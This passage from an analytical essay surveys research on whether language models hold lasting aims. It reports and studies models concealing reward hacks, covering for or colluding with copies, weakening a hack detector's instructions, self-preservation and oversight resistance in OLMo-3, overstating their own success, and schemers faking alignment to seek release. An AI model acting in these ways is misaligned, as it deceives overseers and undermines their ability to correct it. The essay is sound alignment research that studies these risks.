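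Another test makes attachment to the first goal a less likely explanation. The system prompt asked for profit, and the user message right after it asked for lower emissions. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the user, so it readily gave up an assigned goal when openly asked to. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. However, the agent had not yet done any work, so it had no half-finished task to abandon.

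GPT-5.1 kept its goal under pressure, recovered from another model's drift and still accepted a new goal when the system prompt changed. A model can evidently be both hard to distract and easy to redirect, as one would expect of an instruction-follower. All the goals came from prompts, and Arike and colleagues note that they did not study goals acquired in training. Their results therefore show how long a model keeps an assigned goal within one continuous record, but cannot establish whether its weights contain a goal that would reappear in the next one.

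### How hard models try

A strong general aim of finishing tasks well should also affect how much effort a model makes. Poor results do not prove a lack of effort, since the model may be incapable of doing better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

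$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{r-r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $r$ is the model's average score on a task, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random actions, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average score that a policy with the same relevant abilities could get. A value of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

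One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a good estimate took several. The researchers also gave each model the measuring job separately, to find out how well it could measure. For example, random choices might give a tower of 15.0 centimetres on average, while a model that measured as well as it can would reach 17.4. If the model's towers average 16.8, its goal-directedness is its gain over random choices, 1.8, divided by the possible gain, 2.4, which is 0.75.

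Most of the eight models scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness, on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task, although they measured reasonably well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. These results are evidence against those models having a strong aim to finish tasks well, but Everitt and colleagues tested them in early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The coding agents that now work on a repair for hours might do considerably better.

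Models that were more directed on one task tended to be more directed on the others. The measure was also consistent with other signs of persistence, such as whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is one of the few results about what a model carries from task to task. However, all the tasks involved building with blocks, and the tendency that carried over was to work hard at whatever the prompt asked, which a diligent instruction-follower would also do.

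In a newer experiment, a model sometimes went after something its task did not require. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, find its way through a grid to a goal square in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves in that version were toward the key.

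A model that aims to finish the task has no reason to collect a useless key. The prompt's explanation of keys and doors may have suggested that the key mattered, and the model may also have learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. Either way, its behaviour resembles a habit triggered by a familiar object more than a general aim of completing tasks.

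## Whether a constant aim amounts to a drive

A model that fetches a key it does not need may have only a habit. Even if training gave a model the constant aim of getting a high score from the grader in every task, that aim could still be very different from hunger. Hunger lasts over time, holds across situations, causes action without instruction and resists interruption.

### A wish for a high score, compared with hunger

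If a language model wishes for a high score on its current task, that wish ends with the task. The wish could still come from a drive, in this case a disposition in the weights to want a high score on whatever task comes next, just as a mouse's passing urge to eat comes from a lasting disposition to become hungry. But unlike a meal, which leaves the mouse better fed the next day, a high score on one task adds nothing to the score on the next.

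Whether the aim holds across situations depends on what the model does when it doubts that anyone is grading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a "conditioning" model, which acts as though it were in training however strong the evidence that it isn't, and a "non-conditioning" model, which gives the aim less weight as training seems less likely. Suppose a high score from cheating is worth 10 to a model if someone is grading, and its other motives make honesty worth 3. A non-conditioning model that puts the chance of grading at 20 percent values cheating at 2 and stays honest. A conditioning model cheats given the same evidence, because it acts as though someone were grading and still values cheating at 10.

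Training gives conditioning models some advantage, because a non-conditioning model may reduce its effort when it mistakes training for deployment. The advantage is small if, during training, the model is never as sure that it has been deployed as it is in real use.

No user asks for a high score, so a model that pursues one is acting without instruction. Hunger depends less on the situation, because an animal gets hungry again even in a cage with no food, whereas a model without a task has nothing to score well on.

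A model that wants a high score resists a user's "stop" only if stopping would lower its score. Reinforcement learning does not steadily increase this resistance. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model, for behaviour such as self-preservation, gathering resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate of such behaviour was 25.0 percent before reinforcement learning, 46.1 percent about 200 steps into it and 11.8 percent at the end. In preliminary results for the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 percent between the first and last checkpoints. Because these rates measure behaviour, we can't tell from them whether an underlying aim weakened or the model stopped acting on it.

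### One episode or all of them

An aim that ends with the episode gives a model no reason to plan beyond it. Redwood Research counts all the actions that share a reward as one episode. If a model repairs a program and then gets a separate reward for admitting any cheating, the admission is therefore its own episode, even in the same conversation. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) warns that people move too quickly from "the model wants the reward that training pressures it to maximise" to "the model wants to maximise reward over all time."

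The two aims can lead to different behaviour in such a confession. Suppose an honest admission earns 1 and a concealed hack earns 0. A model that pursues only the present reward admits the hack, but one that also pursues reward in later episodes has a reason to conceal it, because developers might repair the flaw it exploited. If it does conceal the hack, it loses the point, and training weakens the wider aim. Similarly, when several copies work on one program and each is rewarded for its own part, a copy that spends time helping another loses reward. Tampering with a grader to help future episodes also wastes steps, and a monitor may penalise it.

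These pressures exist only where episodes affect one another. If every task is isolated, the narrow and the wide aim earn the same reward, and the model may keep whichever it had first, which could well be the wide one. Pretraining text usually refers to an AI system as a single thing with a single name, and developers often train a consistent character into the model. "My reward" might therefore come to mean the reward of every copy. In one experiment, researchers asked a model that had learned to hack rewards to write instructions for a program that detects such hacking. The model deliberately weakened the instructions, although the program would not grade that episode. This is weak evidence for a wide aim, because the researchers had set out to produce a reward hacker.

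A model that wants reward for all its copies might learn to hide this aim in training so that training doesn't change it. This would be harder than for a model that wants paperclips, which cannot make any during training and so loses little by behaving well. The model that wants reward for its copies can get some immediately by covering for one of them, and each time doing so lowers its own reward, training weakens the aim. The change required is also small, since training only has to narrow what the model counts as itself.

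Inspection by developers, by contrast, tends to remove aims limited to the present episode. A model with such an aim gains nothing from being released, so it has no reason to hide the aim, and developers are more likely to notice it and train it away. An episode-bound aim therefore seems more likely where training episodes interact, but inspection and isolated tasks could both leave in place an aim that extends beyond the episode.

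### Whose score the model wants

Two hungry mice compete for one pellet because each wants to fill its own stomach. In the same way, "a high score for me" refers to a different score in every copy of a model. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, one reward-seeking copy would willingly report another to gain reward. If every copy instead wants a certain warehouse to be full, it does not matter to them which copy fills it.

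Let $R_i$ be the score of copy $i$. A copy with a self-regarding aim ranks outcomes by $R_i$ alone, while a copy that aims at reward for all copies ranks them by the sum $\sum_j R_j$. Suppose a copy can help another, which would raise the other's score from 0.2 to 0.9 but lower its own from 0.9 to 0.7. A self-regarding copy refuses because it would lose 0.2. A copy with the shared aim helps because the sum would rise by 0.5.

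GRPO could even make copies of a model compete, because it compares each attempt with the average of its group. A copy that sabotaged the other attempts would lower that average and increase its own advantage. In ordinary training the copies run separately and cannot interfere with one another, but Redwood Research lists a desire for relative reward among the aims that training might produce.

Self-regarding aims are often easy to satisfy. If a model wants a high score, its developers could give it one, whereas a wish for as many full warehouses as possible has no natural limit. But other people could also offer the model a high score, and a copy with larger ambitions might promise the other copies reward for helping it. Separate aims make it harder for copies to cooperate, but don't rule it out.

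### Three aims that earn the same reward

Redwood Research uses "fitness-seekers" for models that want reward or something closely tied to being selected by training. Besides models that want reward on the whole episode, they include models that want the return on their present action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, the two kinds behave alike.

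Aiming for the final score and aiming for the return on an action can lead to different choices if developers also score individual actions. Suppose a clear method gets 0.6 in immediate approval and leads to an expected final score of 0.5, while a quick method gets 0.1 and leads to 0.8. A model that aims for the final score chooses the quick method, but one that aims for the return on its action chooses the clear method, because approval and expected final score add up to 1.1 for the clear method and 0.9 for the quick one.

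A third kind wants its own patterns of thought to keep influencing the model's behavior, particularly after release, even if this means giving up reward.

| Situation | Wants reward on the episode | Wants return on the action | Wants continued influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers truthfully offer control of the reward in a sealed environment | Accepts if it believes them | Accepts if the present action benefits | Declines, because accepting could end its use |
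| It monitors a copy that is cheating | Reports the copy if reporting scores well | Reports the copy if reporting scores well | May stay silent, because exposure could lead developers to withdraw the model |
| A plan needs many steps to pay off | Follows the plan if it pays off within the episode | Takes each step only if that step's own return is high | Follows the plan if it helps the model stay in use |

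An aim of keeping influence comes closest to hunger in resisting interruption, because a model with this aim would try to avoid losing influence. Redwood Research worries that developers could produce this aim by accident. If they keep retraining models that visibly chase reward, they may select one that avoids notice. The aim could also be left over from scheming. A model that sought release to pursue a long-term goal might lose that goal, because training never required it, but still seek release.

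Real models would probably have mixed motives. A slight wish for long-term power would hardly matter when a model has to give up a large reward to act on it, but it could matter a lot when the model would lose almost no reward by undermining the developers. Likewise, a slight preference for honesty could determine how a non-conditioning model behaves once it believes that nobody is grading.

### Reward as an end or as a means

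A model can also want reward as a means to something else. Carlsmith calls such a model an instrumental training-gamer, and calls a model that values reward on the episode for its own sake a terminal training-gamer. The instrumental model's further goal could be harmless, as when it wants its developers to get raises and expects its high scores to help. Schemers, in Carlsmith's sense, seek reward to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems.

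One way this could work is for a model to protect its goal from training. Carlsmith borrows an example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers train a robot to go to location A, but its goal is to reach B. If it heads for B during training, the updates will change its goal, so it goes to A until training ends and then goes to B. Carlsmith compares this to a composer whose employer uses a machine to keep adjusting the composer's brain to make them a better engineer. The composer might work hard at engineering in the hope that the machine would then leave their love of music alone. The plan might fail, because training could keep changing the goal even while the model scores well. In 2023 Carlsmith estimated about a 25 percent chance of substantial scheming by a goal-directed model that understood its own training and was somewhat above human level.

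If a model wants reward only as a means to another goal, its wish for a high score is not itself the drive. The wish would disappear once high scores stopped being useful, while the goal remained. Researchers can separate an end from its usual benefits in animals, which will work for calorie-free saccharin and so must want the sweet taste whether or not it feeds them. The equivalent test for a model is to offer it reward that brings no later advantage, as in the sealed environment. But the model has to believe the offer, and if it suspects a trap, it may decline even if it wants reward for its own sake.

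Ordinary behaviour gives even less information, because both kinds of model do what they believe the grader rewards as long as oversight is present. Højmark and colleagues therefore do not try to distinguish them, and their finding that the late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader is compatible with either kind.

People who studied that checkpoint disagree about how to classify it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher reports that a common first reaction was to call it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and worry less, but concludes that "we can't tell what it is". Almost any prompt about reward made the model reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, so the result of an honest offer would have been unclear.

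A reader replied that the behaviour was already fairly revealing, because a model that follows a hint about its reward against the user's instructions exposes a fault that developers can easily train away. A coherent schemer, or a model that wanted continued influence, would not take that risk.

The researcher answered that the checkpoint had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to think that openly chasing reward would have bad consequences for it. Developers rarely delay a release over such small offences, and the model might have known this. A long-term goal might also have produced a habit of chasing reward that could persist without the goal. The researcher doubted that this model was secretly pursuing a long-term goal in any coherent way, because it was not capable enough at long tasks.

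The reader's argument is good evidence against a careful schemer, but it doesn't exclude one that was confused or judged the risk to be small. The written reasoning does not settle the matter. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* calls it compatible with "many mutually exclusive stories" about the model's reasons. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* concludes more firmly that even the most sinister-looking reasoning that models such as o1 and o3 wrote in ordinary training seemed to come from a deep desire to solve the task for its own sake. That would also be a terminal aim, but directed at the task instead of the reward.

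### What could make a short-lived aim last

Longer episodes would give a model that seeks reward within an episode more time to pursue the same aim. A model that expects a reward after writing one test has little time for elaborate plans. If it regards months of work as a single episode, it could have time to benefit from gathering resources or escaping supervision before the reward arrives. In an exchange about *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant argued that power-seeking should appeal to a model only if it helps within the period that training rewards, which was short at the time. The participant also responded to the concern that training for short-term aims might accidentally produce long-term ones too, saying that this showed only that it might happen.

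Memory could carry an aim from one episode to the next. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), describes three ways to give a model memory: summarising earlier work in its context, retrieving stored notes, and fine-tuning the weights on new experience. Only fine-tuning could put a new aim into the weights, but notes can change how a model acts on the aims it already has. Herd's example is an agent committed to helping people that concludes "people" includes some animals or AI systems. If it stores that conclusion, its later actions could change considerably even though its commitment has not.

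Redwood Research argues that long-term aims spread more easily through memory, because a model that wants power in ten years has a reason to leave instructions for the next task, while one that wants only a high score on the present task does not. Redwood's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes how a model that schemes only occasionally could come to scheme consistently through its long-term memory. The aim would have to arise only once, and its spread would then depend on how many later runs each affected run converts. If the average is 0.5, one case leads to an average of two affected runs in total, including the first, and the aim dies out. If it is above 1, the number of affected runs can keep growing until few runs are left to convert.

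In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research gives a real example of misalignment spreading, though not of a long-term aim doing so. For a while, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, where other runs of the model could read its posts. Redwood thinks an ambitious aim was quite unlikely to spread among the models of early 2026, because they were not reliable or stealthy enough and planned poorly over long periods.

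A critic commenting on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds that selection among written memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The critic thinks power-seeking is very unlikely to appear after release if training has not produced it, but concedes that this argument is weaker if developers fight scheming hard in training and not at all afterwards.

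*Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes testing whether a well-behaved model continues misbehaviour it finds in its context. In similar investment experiments by Menon and colleagues, some models adopted another model's drift from its goal, while GPT-5.1 recovered.

Reflection might also change an aim. A model that has always sought reward may find convincing evidence that it is no longer in training and that no reward exists. It could keep acting as though reward existed, fall back on its other motives, or reflect on what it wants. Redwood Research expects the outcome of such reflection to be unpredictable, partly because "reward" means little to a system that controls its own reward process. Long-term aims might prevail, since a model with short-term aims has no reason to preserve them. Herd suggests that reflection could make a model's values more coherent and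 eventually stable, which might be good or bad depending on its initial values.

Hunger does not depend on reflection in this way, since a person who decides that hunger is pointless will still get hungry. A model's conclusions about its motives are just text, and they carry over to the next episode only if they are saved in its notes or trained into its weights.

### Reflexes left over from training

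All of this assumes that the model has an aim. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a summer 2026 essay, argues that users mostly meet a "bundle of miscellaneous habits" that paid off in training and no longer do. It distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. Claude Opus, for example, tends to make its work look more successful than it is, and continues to do so even after readily agreeing with a user that this is unwelcome. If it were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was pleased, learning that the user disliked the habit should have changed its behaviour.

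Such a reflex could have all four marks, lasting as long as the weights, appearing in many tasks, needing no instruction and persisting when a user objects. It would still not be a drive, because an agent with a drive seeks something and changes its methods when they stop working. Chen and colleagues' hungry mice pressed the lever that delivered food and mostly ignored the dummy, so they had no fixed urge to press levers.

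The essay also points out that a model that sought reward unconditionally would be much harder to use, because it would waste effort on tricks that worked in training but are obviously useless elsewhere. Yet OpenAI's Sol model is good at software design, where quality is hard to check automatically. A critic replied that developers probably train for design quality by having other models grade designs against rubrics. Another participant suggested that realistic prompts and complicated graders make the criteria hard to guess, so sensible, helpful work becomes the easiest way to score well.

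The same critic cited experiments by Højmark and colleagues in which models changed their code to suit new beliefs about the grader, which a fixed reflex would not do. The essay's author had already accepted that models adapt to what they think graders want, and claimed only that this depends on context and does not explain most everyday behaviour. That position fits the evidence well, since the experiments covered coding tasks and found weaker effects in some than in others. A more direct test would apply the same method to Opus's habit of overstating its success. If the habit faded when the model came to believe that graders penalise it, that would be evidence of an aim behind it.
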